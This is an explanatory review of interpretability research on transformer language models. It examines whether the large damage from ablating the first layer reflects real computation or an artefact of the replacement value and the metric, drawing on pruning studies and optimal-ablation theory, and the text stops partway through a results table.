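# Large ablation effects in early transformer layers: computation or measurement artefact?

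## What an ablation measures and why early layers raise a question

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. It processes the text through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 and 48 in the largest. To find out what one layer contributes, researchers often use ablation, which means disabling the layer while the model runs and measuring how much worse the predictions become. Disabling the first layer usually damages the predictions far more than disabling a layer in the middle. The first layer may perform some especially important computation, but several other things could produce the same damage, and some of them have little to do with how much the layer computes.

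### How a transformer builds a prediction

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table holds one vector, a list of numbers, for each token in that vocabulary. In GPT-2 small the list has 768 entries, according to the configuration in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026). GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps at each token position. Every layer computes an update from the stream and adds it back:

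h_l = h_(l−1) + f_l(h_(l−1))

Here h_l is the stream after layer l, and f_l is everything that happens inside that layer. Layer numbers start at zero, so h_(−1) is the embedding that enters the first layer. Some papers start at one, so layer numbers can differ by one between papers.

Each layer has an attention part and an MLP, or feed-forward part. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) gives the equations for both. Attention moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of vectors derived from them. The MLP applies the same function to every position separately. Context can therefore enter a position only through attention, although an MLP may then process it.

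Models differ in how they connect the two parts. Write A for attention, M for the MLP and LN for the normalisation step described below. In a sequential layer the MLP works on a stream that already includes the attention output:

f_l(h) = A(LN(h)) + M(LN(h + A(LN(h))))

In a parallel layer both parts start from the same stream:

f_l(h) = A(LN(h)) + M(LN(h))

GPT-2 and Llama models use the sequential form, while Pythia, a family of models built for research, uses the parallel one, as Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) note in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. The difference matters most at layer 0, where the MLP's output can depend on the surrounding text only in a sequential model, because in a parallel model that MLP receives only the embedding. It also matters when someone disables attention alone, because in a sequential layer this also changes the MLP's input.

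The normalisation step rescales the stream to a standard size before a part of the layer uses it. Since it comes before the computation, researchers speak of pre-layer normalisation. The usual formula subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale γ and shift b:

LN(h) = γ · (h − mean(h)) / sd(h) + b

Doubling every entry of h doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so LN(h) stays the same. The effect of each contribution on the next computation therefore depends on its size relative to the rest of the stream. The stream itself keeps its original size, because normalisation acts only on the copy that enters A or M.

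After the last layer, the model normalises the stream again and multiplies it by an output matrix to produce one score per vocabulary token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Some models have tied embeddings, which means they reuse the embedding table, transposed, as the output matrix. GPT-2 and the smaller Qwen3 models do this, while Pythia and OLMo 2 keep two separate matrices, as Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) report in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*. A tied table must both supply the input vectors for layer 0 and distinguish between candidate next tokens at the end.

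### Removing a layer while keeping the skip path

The simplest way to disable a layer is to bypass it. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, write the operation as replacing the layer's output by its input. In the notation above that means setting f_l to zero, which leaves

h_l = h_(l−1)

The stream passes unchanged along the skip path, the direct route that the addition provides. It still contains the embedding and the updates from all earlier layers. If layer 0 is bypassed, layer 1 receives the raw embedding.

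Writing the final stream as a sum shows what else changes:

h_final = h_(−1) + f_0(h_(−1)) + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_1) + …

Bypassing layer 0 deletes the term f_0, but it also alters h_0 and with it the input of layer 1. Layer 1's changed output then alters the input of layer 2, and so on through the model. In a 12-layer model, bypassing layer 0 changes the inputs of 11 other layers, while bypassing the last layer changes none. Position alone could therefore explain some of the imbalance between early and late layers, but it would predict a gradual decline across layers. Layer 1 still has ten layers after it, so a steep drop between layer 0 and layer 1 needs further explanation.

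A bypass is one member of a larger family. In general an ablation replaces the layer's update with some vector c that no longer carries its normal information:

h_l = h_(l−1) + c

Zero ablation sets c to zero, which for a whole layer is the same as a bypass. Mean ablation sets c to the layer's average output over a collection of texts. Resample ablation sets c to the layer's output on another, randomly chosen text. Li and Janson add optimal ablation, which sets c to the constant that harms the model's predictions least. All of these methods also apply to smaller components, such as an MLP or a single attention head (one of the parallel units in the attention part).

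Ablating f_l is easily confused with patching the residual stream, a much more drastic intervention. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists both the residual stream and the output of an MLP or head as possible targets. Overwriting f_l leaves the skip path intact, whereas overwriting h_l also discards the skip path, including the embedding and everything that earlier layers wrote. Copying h_l at every position from a second text of the same length makes the model produce its prediction for that text, whichever layer is chosen. Stream patching is informative only when restricted to certain positions or to pairs of texts that differ in a controlled way, and its effects are not comparable with ablation scores.

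### Scoring the damage

A language model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The ablation score is the difference that the ablation makes to the average loss:

score = loss of the ablated model − loss of the original model

*What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (Abbes, Islah and colleagues, 2026) calls this quantity "Necessity" and uses a bypass as the ablation. If the probability of the right token falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the loss on that token rises by the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, so an average rise of 2.3 multiplies perplexity by ten. The same damage therefore looks more dramatic in perplexity than in loss.

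The loss compares the model with the text. One can also compare the ablated model with the original model, and the standard measure for this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With p for the original probabilities and q for the ablated ones, summed over every token v in the vocabulary,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

KL divergence is zero when p and q are identical and grows as q assigns less probability to tokens that are likely under p. It can disagree with the change in loss. Li and Janson imagine a model that computes a good prediction and then adds noise, which changes its answers without making them better or worse on average. Ablating a component that only adds such noise would leave the average loss unchanged but give a KL divergence well above zero.

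Top-1 agreement, a cruder measure, is the share of positions at which the ablated and original models have the same most likely next token. Tao and colleagues report the rate of disagreement instead, over 4,608 predictions for each layer they bypass. The figure is easy to read, but it misses any change that leaves the top token the same, and a token whose probability drops from 0.9 to 0.4 may well still be the most likely. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such all-or-nothing metrics can hide a component that contributes substantially, or give all the credit to the one that happens to push the result over the threshold. They recommend continuous metrics for exploratory work.

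### What could make the first layer's score so large

An appendix to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that when layers were deleted one at a time, only the first, layer 0, was crucial, and deleting any other barely raised perplexity. This is puzzling because, in the residual equation, layer 0 adds a vector to the stream just as every other layer does, and it does so when the stream holds only isolated tokens and their positions.

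One way to sort the possible explanations is to split the layer's output into parts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) divides the output of an attention head into its average and the variation around that average. Dividing the variation once more, according to the current token w, gives for layer 0

f_0 = μ + t(w) + r

where μ is the average output over all text, t(w) is the amount by which the average for token w departs from μ, and r is whatever remains. The remainder r differs between two occurrences of the same token, so it reflects the preceding text and the position. Zero ablation removes all three parts and mean ablation leaves μ in place. The split is exact as arithmetic, but the damage from losing each part need not add up to the total, since later layers respond to the stream in a nonlinear way.

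**Context-dependent computation.** The model may need r. For example, layer 0 might gather information from neighbouring tokens that later layers use and cannot recover for themselves. *First Attentions Last* (2025) reports that in two GPT-2 models (774 million and 1.5 billion parameters), omitting only the first layer's attention raised perplexity far more than omitting only a later layer's. Because context enters only through attention, this suggests that the model needs context gathered in the first layer. It does not prove it, since an attention head can also place its weight on the current token or add nearly the same vector everywhere. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) reports a more specific result from copying the attention output of an early layer (number 1 in the paper) between pairs of short texts. The copy closed 50.8% of the gap between the model's late representations of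 the two texts when each text was one word split into two pieces, compared with 6.2% for ordinary two-word sequences.

**Re-encoding of the current token.** The model may need t(w). If so, layer 0 translates the embedding into a form that later layers can use, and bypassing it leaves them with the untranslated version. Lad and colleagues draw this conclusion from their own ablations and describe the first layer as an extension of the embedding. Their wording slightly overstates the case by treating the layer as a function of the current token only, since layer 0 also contains attention. Still, *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports a measurement on GPT-2 small that fits the idea well. Subtracting the original token embedding from the stream just after the MLP of layer 0 changed the average loss from 3.047 to 3.044, so the later layers evidently no longer needed it.

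Tied embeddings are one reason a translation might be necessary. Lopardo and colleagues compared two training runs of the OLMo-1B model, one tied and one untied, and found that the tied table resembled the untied output matrix (mean similarity 0.719 after alignment) more than the untied input table (0.525). Layer 0 of a tied model therefore starts from vectors shaped largely for output. Tying cannot fully explain the first-layer collapse, because Lad and colleagues also saw it in Pythia models, which are untied.

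The model may need μ, the roughly constant vector that layer 0 adds on every input, even though μ carries no information about the text. Later layers develop during training with that vector present and may fail without it. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's example of a head that adds the value 100 to the stream on every input, which would look vital under zero ablation. In the small model which that paper examines, replacing the outputs of the first-layer heads with their averages raised the squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, so the varying part of those outputs hardly mattered. That model works on number sequences, so its result is weak evidence about the size of the effect in a language model, but the comparison of zero with mean ablation applies there too.

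**Disturbance from the replacement value.** The vector c may itself do harm. Li and Janson distinguish the loss of information about the input from the insertion of misleading information, and an ablation score includes the effects of both. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the seemingly neutral value of zero is arbitrary for the model. Training normally never produces a stream without any layer-0 update, so later layers may respond to one erratically. This cause is the most clearly a measurement artefact. The constant signal is an intermediate case, since the dependence is real but reveals nothing about how the model processes a particular text.

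Later layers can enlarge the damage from an ablation if each one increases the error it receives, or shrink it if a backup component takes over part of the missing work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which such compensation replaced about 70% of the lost contribution, so the ablation showed only 30% of it. In interior layers of a small Pythia model, Tao and colleagues measured the size of the missing update separately from the response of the remaining layers. Over training, the missing update grew, while the response to a disturbance of equal relative size shrank. Two layers may therefore have the same ablation score for quite different reasons.

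### Dependence on a layer and what the layer computes

A large ablation score shows that a model depends on a layer, but not what the layer computes. If layer 0 is a pure lookup table, with one fixed output vector for each token, and later layers use only those vectors, the model will fail without it. Layer 0 would then have a very large and genuine ablation score, even though it does no contextual computation.

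In real models, too, the damage from interfering with a layer can be out of proportion to the complexity of its function. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) fits a linear map, about the simplest function available, to the layer 0 MLP of a Llama model. The map explained 96% of the variance in the MLP's output, but replacing the MLP with it raised perplexity by 76. In GPT-2, the linear map explained only 79% of the variance at layer 0, yet the replacement raised perplexity by only 2.6. Neither the complexity of a layer's function nor the damage from interfering with it can therefore be inferred from the other.

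A layer's "importance" can mean more than one property. Abbes and colleagues compared the loss from bypassing each layer with how much fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) changes its weights. In every transformer they tested up to 14 billion parameters, the two measures ranked the layers in opposite orders, with the loss greatest near the input and the weight changes greatest near the output.

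*Thinking Sparks!* treats a large zero-ablation effect only as evidence that a component is necessary under complete removal. This reading is sensible for layer 0 too, because the score is direct evidence of whether the trained model relies on the layer's output. Learning what the layer computes requires restoring parts of that output separately, for example by restoring its average for the current token and measuring how much of the ablation effect remains.

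## What layer-removal experiments find

Lad and colleagues ran the widest test of the first-layer effect, on GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used one million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. At each depth they either bypassed a layer or swapped two neighbouring layers. They plotted KL divergence and top-1 agreement for four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and benchmark scores for the wider set follow a similar pattern.

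### Deleting a layer and swapping two layers

The models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy without retraining. That range cannot include interventions on the first layer, which were catastrophic in every model, whatever its size or family. Interventions near the end of the network also did more harm than those in the middle.

Without its first layer, a model spread its probability over many tokens, so its predictions had very high entropy. This rules out the simple explanation that the deletion pushes every prediction towards the same token. It doesn't show whether the later layers lack information or respond erratically to unfamiliar input, since either could flatten the output.

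The swap helps to narrow down what goes wrong. Take two neighbouring layers, a and then b, and write h for the stream that enters a. The three versions of the model then produce:

original: h + f_a(h) + f_b(h + f_a(h))

a deleted: h + f_b(h)

a and b swapped: h + f_b(h) + f_a(h + f_b(h))

Whether layer a is deleted or swapped with layer b, b receives a stream that lacks a's update. The swap then adds an update from a, computed from a different input. If each layer's output hardly depends on the other's, the swapped model ends up close to the original, while the model with the deletion still lacks a's update.

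Swapping two adjacent layers in the middle of the network did less damage than deleting one. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that some of the operations there are commutative, meaning that their order matters little. Swapping the first two layers was also catastrophic, so applying layer 0's update one step late does not restore performance. Layer 1 may write something harmful when it receives the raw embedding, or layer 0 may fail when its input already contains layer 1's output. The swap doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, but it is evidence against the idea that deleting layer 0 does damage only because the final sum lacks one large term.

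Lad and colleagues chose zero ablation over mean ablation so that the remaining layers would run in the same order in each deletion as in the matching swap. Their deletions therefore remove the layer's constant output as well as the part that varies with the input.

Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, adds a third intervention, replacement, which copies one layer's weights over another's, so that one layer runs twice and the other not at all. Garcia tried this on every pair of layers in the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, using 100 prompts of 128 tokens, and kept the worse result of the two directions. Replacement between layers 0 and 1 gave a KL divergence of 2.60, while the other 22 neighbouring pairs stayed below 0.10, so the break between the first layer and the second is abrupt in this model. Because Garcia kept only the worse result, the 2.60 could come from using layer 1's weights in layer 0's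 place or the reverse.

### Pruning studies since 2024

Much of the earlier evidence comes from pruning, which removes parts of a trained model to make it cheaper to run. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, deleted single layers from Llama-2-7B and Baichuan2-7B and found that the initial layers and the last layer were often the most costly to lose. To choose layers for removal, they introduced a score called Block Influence:

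BI_l = 1 − average cosine similarity between h_(l−1) and h_l

One pruning method scores each layer by how much it turns the direction of the residual stream, and removes the layers with scores nearest zero first. Removing 10 of Llama-2-13B's 40 layers this way reduced its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, only from 55.0% to 52.2%.

The last layer of Llama-2-7B was an exception to the redundancy of deep layers. Deleting it raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only its MLP raised perplexity to 12.35, while deleting only its attention raised perplexity to just 7.65. Men and colleagues suggest that the last MLP works as part of the output classifier, much as Lad and colleagues describe the first layer as an extension of the embedding.

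Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed the block of consecutive layers whose input and output pointed in the most similar directions. They then repaired some of the damage with a small amount of fine-tuning, which they call healing. Llama-2 models could lose roughly half their layers before MMLU accuracy dropped suddenly to chance. The drop came at about 35% for Mistral-7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models.

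Gromov and colleagues also expect shallow layers to be harder to remove, because the change from an early deletion passes through more later layers. They add that deletion should be safe where the stream changes slowly between layers, which they expect only after some number of initial layers. Their pruning results fit this reasoning but test it only indirectly, because the most similar blocks were mostly deep, so the method seldom removed shallow layers.

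Later work supports the overall ordering more than the scores that the 2024 studies used to find it. *ShortGPT* reported a positive correlation between Block Influence and the damage from deletion, but *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs* (2024) found that removing layers from the end backwards was competitive with using more elaborate scores. Garcia then found that Block Influence failed clearly in Llama-3.1-8B, where it selected layers 2, 3 and 5 for removal. Deleting them raised perplexity by 489.5%, compared with 40.4% for three layers chosen at random. An early layer can evidently change the residual stream's direction only slightly and still supply something the model depends on.

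*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) considers attention layers and MLPs separately. It cites results for Mistral in which MMLU accuracy stayed above 0.6 after up to 12 attention layers were removed, but fell below 0.3 after four MLPs were removed. Much of the damage from removing a whole layer may therefore come from losing its MLP. The first attention layer could still be a special case, because it was the only one with notably higher importance in that study's Qwen model. However, the importance score measures how much a layer changes its input, and the Llama result shows that such scores can be unreliable.

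Garcia's experiments on Qwen3-8B also show that the effects of deleting individual layers do not simply add up. Deleting layer 1 raised perplexity by 23.0%, and deleting layers 1 and 2 raised it by 422.8%, but deleting layers 1, 2 and 3 raised it by only 111.8%. Some of the damage in the two-layer case must have come from how layer 3 processed the altered residual stream, because removing layer 3 reduced the damage.

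### Where the damage peaks

A 2026 profile of SmolLM2-135M, a 30-layer model, appears to contradict the first-layer pattern. Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, measured perplexity on ten sentences and found the largest increase at layer 11, far above the increase at layer 1. His "ablation" is not a removal, however. It overwrites a layer's weights with the average of its two neighbours' weights:

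W_l ← (W_(l−1) + W_(l+1)) / 2

The altered layer still runs and adds an update to the stream, but the update may be nonsense. Garcia found that averaging two layers' weights can do orders of magnitude more damage than swapping the same layers would suggest. Wietrzykowski notes that his averaging partly cancels complementary directions in the neighbouring weights, which could make even minor layers look sensitive.

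The formula behind this profile does not apply to the first and last layers, 0 and 29, because each has only one neighbour. The 0.0% that the paper lists for both probably means that they were not tested. A second experiment, which included both layers, added random noise to one layer's weights, with half the standard deviation of those weights. The table below gives both results for selected layers, with the perplexity increases also converted to nats, the unit of loss under natural logarithms. The unaltered model had a perplexity of 22.60.

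| Layer | Perplexity increase after averaging | Same increase in nats | Perplexity after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no valid score | – | 38.6 |
| 1 | +2,737% | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| 8 | +2,396% | 3.2 | 58.4 |
| 10 | +9,871% | 4.6 | 58.7 |
| 11 | +63,419% | 6.5 | 4,323 |
| 17 | −0.6% | −0.01 | 18.5 |
| 29 | no valid score | – | 1,289 |

Layer 11 is unusually sensitive to both disturbances, so averaging alone probably doesn't explain its sensitivity. Neither experiment shows how the model would perform without layer 11, or whether removing that layer would do more damage than removing layer 0.

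Wietrzykowski labels layers 1 and 2 "input parser", layers 8 and 9 "core reasoning" and layer 11 "model brain". His evidence is the damage scores and a recovery test, in which he added noise to a layer, then trained only that layer for up to 200 steps. Layer 1 recovered poorly, ending at a perplexity of 49.3, compared with 19.6 for layer 24. Poor recovery shows that a layer's weights are hard to restore, but not that the layer parses anything, and the study included no reasoning task to support the "core reasoning" label. Lad and colleagues call the early stage detokenization, and they have more evidence for that name. They found that early attention favours nearby tokens, and they identified a head in Pythia 2.8B that joins the pieces of split words. That head is in layer 2, though, so it does not explain the fragility of layer 0.

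In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) studied models that combine attention with other ways of carrying information along the text. One of these models, Falcon-H1-0.5B, has 36 layers, each with an attention path and a state-space path that process the same input in parallel. The state-space path updates a running summary as it moves through the text. Borobia and colleagues switched off one kind of path throughout the early, middle or late third of the network, leaving the other path and the MLPs running. They then tested the model on benchmarks including MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

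| Path switched off | Third of the network | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | .568 | .400 |
| State-space | Early | .255 | .020 |
| State-space | Middle | .454 | .280 |
| State-space | Late | .538 | .160 |
| Attention | Early | .278 | .040 |
| Attention | Middle | .441 | .000 |
| Attention | Late | .553 | .260 |

On MMLU, removing either path does less damage in each successive third of the model. Each third contains 12 layers, so the table cannot show the effect of the first layer alone, but Borobia and colleagues also ablated single components and found the largest drop at the first state-space layer. The GSM8K results are less orderly. Removing the late state-space paths lowers the score more than removing the middle ones, and removing the middle attention paths brings the score to zero but leaves MMLU well above chance. The GSM8K scores come from only 50 problems, so the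 gap between .040 and .000 is two correct answers.

Borobia and colleagues' second hybrid, Qwen3.5-0.8B, has 24 layers, each using either attention or a faster linear variant. They bypassed six random layers in each of five trials. The one trial that included layer 0 gave a perplexity of 204,370, while the others averaged 350. But in their single-layer tests on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, removing layer 15 caused the largest average drop in accuracy, and removing layer 0 the second largest. Layer 15 is one of the model's six attention layers, and removing all six together raised perplexity only to 625. Removing layer 0 therefore probably harms next-token prediction more than removing layer 15 does.

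Models of quite different design are thus sensitive to losing the first layer but tolerate losing many layers in the second half of the network. The damage does not always decline steadily with depth, however. In Qwen3-8B, Garcia found that deleting layer 6 raised perplexity by 73.9%, about three times the increase from deleting layer 1. Replacement gave a KL divergence too extreme to compute for three neighbouring pairs of layers in that model, all of which included layer 0 or layer 6. The importance of the last layer also varies between models. Llama-2-7B depended on it heavily. When Lad and colleagues swapped the last two layers, GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions, but some other models failed.

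### How the metric shapes the picture

The SmolLM2 profile looks less extreme when measured in nats of loss instead of percentage increases in perplexity. A perplexity increase of p percent adds ln(1 + p/100) nats to the loss. Layer 11's percentage increase is about 23 times layer 1's, but its increase in nats is only about twice as large. Nats are the better unit for comparing layers because equal differences in nats correspond to equal ratios of probability on the correct token.

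Even nats become hard to interpret once a model is badly broken. A model that assigns equal probability to every token in GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 has a loss of ln(50,257), or about 10.8 nats, on any text. SmolLM2, which has a vocabulary of similar size, normally has a loss of 3.1 nats on the ten sentences, so averaging layer 11 brings it to about 9.6, close to the loss of a uniform guess. A loss above 10.8 means the model gives the correct tokens less probability than a uniform guess. Further increases mainly measure how confidently it favours the wrong tokens, so two models may have lost all useful information about the text and still have very different losses.

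Wietrzykowski set the weights of nine "redundant" layers to zero and got a perplexity of 15.5 million, or 16.6 nats. The nine layers with that label in his profile include layers 0 and 29, whose zero scores were probably not measurements. The experiment may therefore have deleted the first and last layers along with seven others, in which case it doesn't show that layers which look harmless individually are indispensable together.

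Gromov and colleagues divide each model's loss by the logarithm of its vocabulary size, so a uniform guess scores 1. This makes losses more comparable between models with vocabularies of different sizes, but a confidently wrong model can still score above 1.

Accuracy has the opposite limitation, because it levels off at chance. Without its early state-space paths, Falcon-H1 scored .255 on MMLU, where guessing gives .25, so the score could not have shown any further damage. Like top-1 agreement, accuracy can also miss gradual damage. In Gromov and colleagues' healed models, MMLU accuracy held steady and then dropped sharply as they removed more layers, while the loss on ordinary web text rose smoothly over the same range.

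The choice of task matters just as much. After *ShortGPT* removed about 27% of Llama-2-7B, MMLU accuracy barely changed, from 45.39% to 43.96%. On XSum, which requires writing a summary, the score fell from 19.40 to 0.67. Gromov and colleagues likewise found that any amount of pruning lowered scores on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations.

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) deleted layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and compared different ways of scoring the models on the same MMLU questions. When they scored the probabilities that the model gave to the available answers, deleting the earliest layers did most of the damage. When the model had to generate text until it reached an answer, deleting middle and deep layers also caused large drops in accuracy. On GSM8K, which also requires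 generated answers, deleting layer 6, 23 or 35 of Qwen3-8B cut accuracy sharply, by more than 50 percentage points in the worst cases. Layer 6 also stood out in Garcia's perplexity results.

Song and colleagues conclude that multi-step reasoning and long-range consistency use the full depth of the network. Accumulating errors could explain part of the difference. If a damaged model picks the same token as the original 95% of the time (the top of Lad and colleagues' range) and its disagreements are independent, it has about an 8% chance of reproducing a 50-token answer exactly. Many of the changes would be harmless, but one wrong digit can spoil a calculation, and the model then builds on the mistake. A middle layer can therefore look dispensable in a test of single-token predictions but still be necessary for a long answer. Further training may not solve the problem. *On the Limits of Layer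 Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) describes a recovery gap in generative reasoning under realistic post-training constraints.

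## How the replacement value changes the result

A replacement value other than zero can give the same layer a very different score, even if that value contains just as little information about the text as zero does. Comparing the two scores helps to distinguish the damage caused by missing information from the damage caused by the replacement itself.

### Deletion and spoofing

Ablation replaces a component's normal output on a text x, written A(x), with a vector a. Li and Janson use "deletion" for the loss of the information that A(x) carried, and "spoofing" for the harm done by misleading information in the replacement. With spoofing, the later layers may respond as if the text were a different one, or the replacement may conflict with information from other components and produce a state that never occurred in training.

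Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a model that has two possible inputs and two labels. The model relies entirely on one component to distinguish the inputs, and it always gives the correct label a probability of 1. If an ablation only removed the component's information, the model should give each label a probability of one half, so the KL divergence from its original output would be ln 2, or about 0.69. If the ablation instead inserts the component's output for the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the divergence is infinite. Both ablations remove the component's information about the true input, so the extra damage in the second case comes from spoofing.

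Resampling the output of layer 0 could easily do both kinds of harm. Suppose the position of the word "cat" receives the update that layer 0 produced for "seven" in another text. The stream now contains the embedding of "cat" and layer 0's encoding of "seven". If later layers normally use layer 0's encoding of the token, they lose the usual encoding of "cat" and receive a misleading one. The embedding still identifies the word, so resampling removes a usable form of the information more than the information itself.

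Many researchers attribute this damage to the model being "out of distribution", meaning that its internal state is unlike any in training. Li and Janson find this description too broad. The outputs of a model's components are so closely related that changing almost any one of them creates an unfamiliar combination, and some of those combinations are harmless. A replacement can also do harm while staying within the normal range, as in the two-label example. So although a zero update from layer 0 is unusual, that doesn't prove its unusualness caused the damage.

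### The constant that does the least harm

Optimal ablation is an attempt to keep spoofing as low as possible. Let M(x) be the model's normal prediction, and let M(x; a) be its prediction when the component's output is a and the later layers respond to that change. The average damage from a constant a is

g(a) = average over x of KL( M(x) ‖ M(x; a) )

The optimal constant a* is the value of a that makes g(a) smallest, and the optimal ablation score is g(a*).

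No replacement that is independent of the text can have a lower score. To see why, let A be such a replacement, either fixed, as in zero and mean ablation, or random, as in resample ablation. Consider the cases in which A takes one particular value a. Because A is independent of the text, these cases contain the same mix of texts as before, so their average damage is g(a). Averaging over all the values that A can take gives

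score of A = average of g(A) ≥ g(a*)

since an average of g cannot be smaller than its minimum. The same argument works for the ordinary loss on the next token, although the best constant may then be different.

The proof fails if the replacement depends on the text. For example, a component's average output for the current token can supply useful information and score below g(a*). Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is independent of the input, and partial otherwise. Adding random noise to A(x) is a partial ablation because the result still depends on the input.

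Neither a* nor A carries information about the text, so both delete the same information. Any excess over the optimal score is therefore spoofing, meaning damage that comes from how later layers respond to the replacement value itself.

The optimal score can still include some spoofing, because there may be no value that later layers treat as an absence of information. Suppose the later step in the two-label model instead gives one label a probability of 99% whenever the component's output is positive, and gives the other label 99% whenever it is not. If the two inputs are equally common, any constant produces a confident answer that is wrong half the time, for a score of about 2.25. An even guess would score about 0.64, so about 1.6 of the score is spoofing that no constant can avoid.

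Training with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, can make zero a neutral replacement value. The later layers adapt to zeros, so zero ablation becomes a better measure of deletion. But Li and Janson point out that dropout changes the model under study. It also encourages the network to spread the same work over many components, which makes each component's role harder to identify.

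Spoofing in this sense also covers more than measurement error. The optimal constant a* can restore the constant part of layer 0's output, so any damage that zero ablation does by removing that part counts as spoofing, even if the trained model depends on it. A score far above the optimal one shows that a fixed vector could replace part of what layer 0 supplies, but the model may still need that part.

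Li and Janson have no formula for a*, so they search for it by gradient descent, usually starting from the component's mean output. The search may not find the best constant, in which case the reported optimal score is too high and the excess over it understates the spoofing.

In GPT-2 small, carefully tuned constants evidently could not make arbitrary parts of the model perform a task in which they normally play no role. Li and Janson tested this by keeping a small set of connections between components and replacing the rest with tuned constants. On a task that requires the model to predict a name, randomly chosen sets had a loss of 2.72, compared with 0.18 for sets selected to perform the task. These runs used only 200 batches of tuning, where a full run uses 10,000, but smaller checks suggested that longer tuning would have done little to lower the random sets' loss.

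### Two worked examples

Suppose a component's output is a single number, 10 + v, where v varies between texts with mean 0 and variance 1. A linear readout passes the number on unchanged, and the damage is the squared difference from the normal result. The three standard replacements then cost:

zero: average of (10 + v)² = 100 + 1 = 101

mean: average of (10 + v − 10)² = 1

resample: average of (v − v′)² = 1 + 1 = 2

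Here v′ is the varying part of the output on the other text. Replacing the output with a constant a has an effect of (10 − a)² + 1, which is smallest at a = 10, so the mean is also the optimal constant. Removing v contributes 1 to the effect. Zero ablation adds another 100 by removing the constant 10, and resample ablation adds another 1 by inserting an unrelated v′.

In the second example, the output is +1 for half of the texts and −1 for the other half, and a later step squares it. The result is always 1, so the sign makes no difference. The mean output is 0, so mean ablation changes the result from 1 to 0, although it removes no useful information. Replacing the output with a constant +1 or −1 leaves the result at 1, and so does resampling, since every resampled value is one of these two.

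| Component | Zero | Mean | Resample | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + v, linear readout | 101 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| +1 or −1, then squared | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second example, replacing the value with a constant a gives a loss of (a² − 1)². The mean is at a local maximum of this curve, where the slope is zero, so a gradient search that started exactly there would never move. In practice, an estimated mean would be slightly off and the search could move away, but the example shows how a poor search could leave spoofing in a score labelled optimal.

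Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant replacement under squared loss if the rest of the model responds linearly to the component's output, with a slope that doesn't depend on that output. Otherwise the mean can be arbitrarily bad. The later layers of a transformer are far from linear, and an average of layer 0's outputs over thousands of different tokens may not resemble its output for any real token.

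Miller and colleagues give a general description of what the methods preserve. Mean and resample ablation remove information that varies across the chosen texts and keep information that is constant across them. The choice of texts is therefore part of the ablation. Applied to the split f_0 = μ + t(w) + r, with μ the overall average, t(w) the part specific to the current token and r the remainder, this gives:

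| Replacement for f_0 | What it keeps | What it inserts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | Nothing |
| Mean over varied text | μ | Nothing further |
| Mean at each position of one sentence template | μ, and t(w) wherever the template fixes the token | Average encodings of the tokens that vary |
| Resample from varied text | μ | t(w′) + r′ from another text |
| Optimal | No specific part | The constant that does least harm |

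Mean ablation can make layer 0 look less important when the mean is taken over texts from one template rather than over varied text. If every text has "the" at the fourth position, the mean for that position includes layer 0's usual encoding of "the". The ablation then leaves much of the token re-encoding in place, even though the replacement is the same for every text in the set.

### Measurements on GPT-2 small

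Li and Janson compared six replacement values on the indirect object identification task. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives an apple to someone. GPT-2 small correctly predicts "John". The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, and Li and Janson ablated these 156 components one at a time.

Two of the replacements use the structure of the task. Counterfactual ablation replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different, randomly chosen names, and counterfactual mean ablation uses the average output over such sentences. Li and Janson regard the counterfactual score as perhaps the best of the earlier measures of deletion, because most of the text stays the same and the replacement causes less conflict. The table below includes each method's rank correlation with this score, where 1 means that both rank the components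 in the same order.

| Replacement | Average score | Median ratio of optimal score to this score | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
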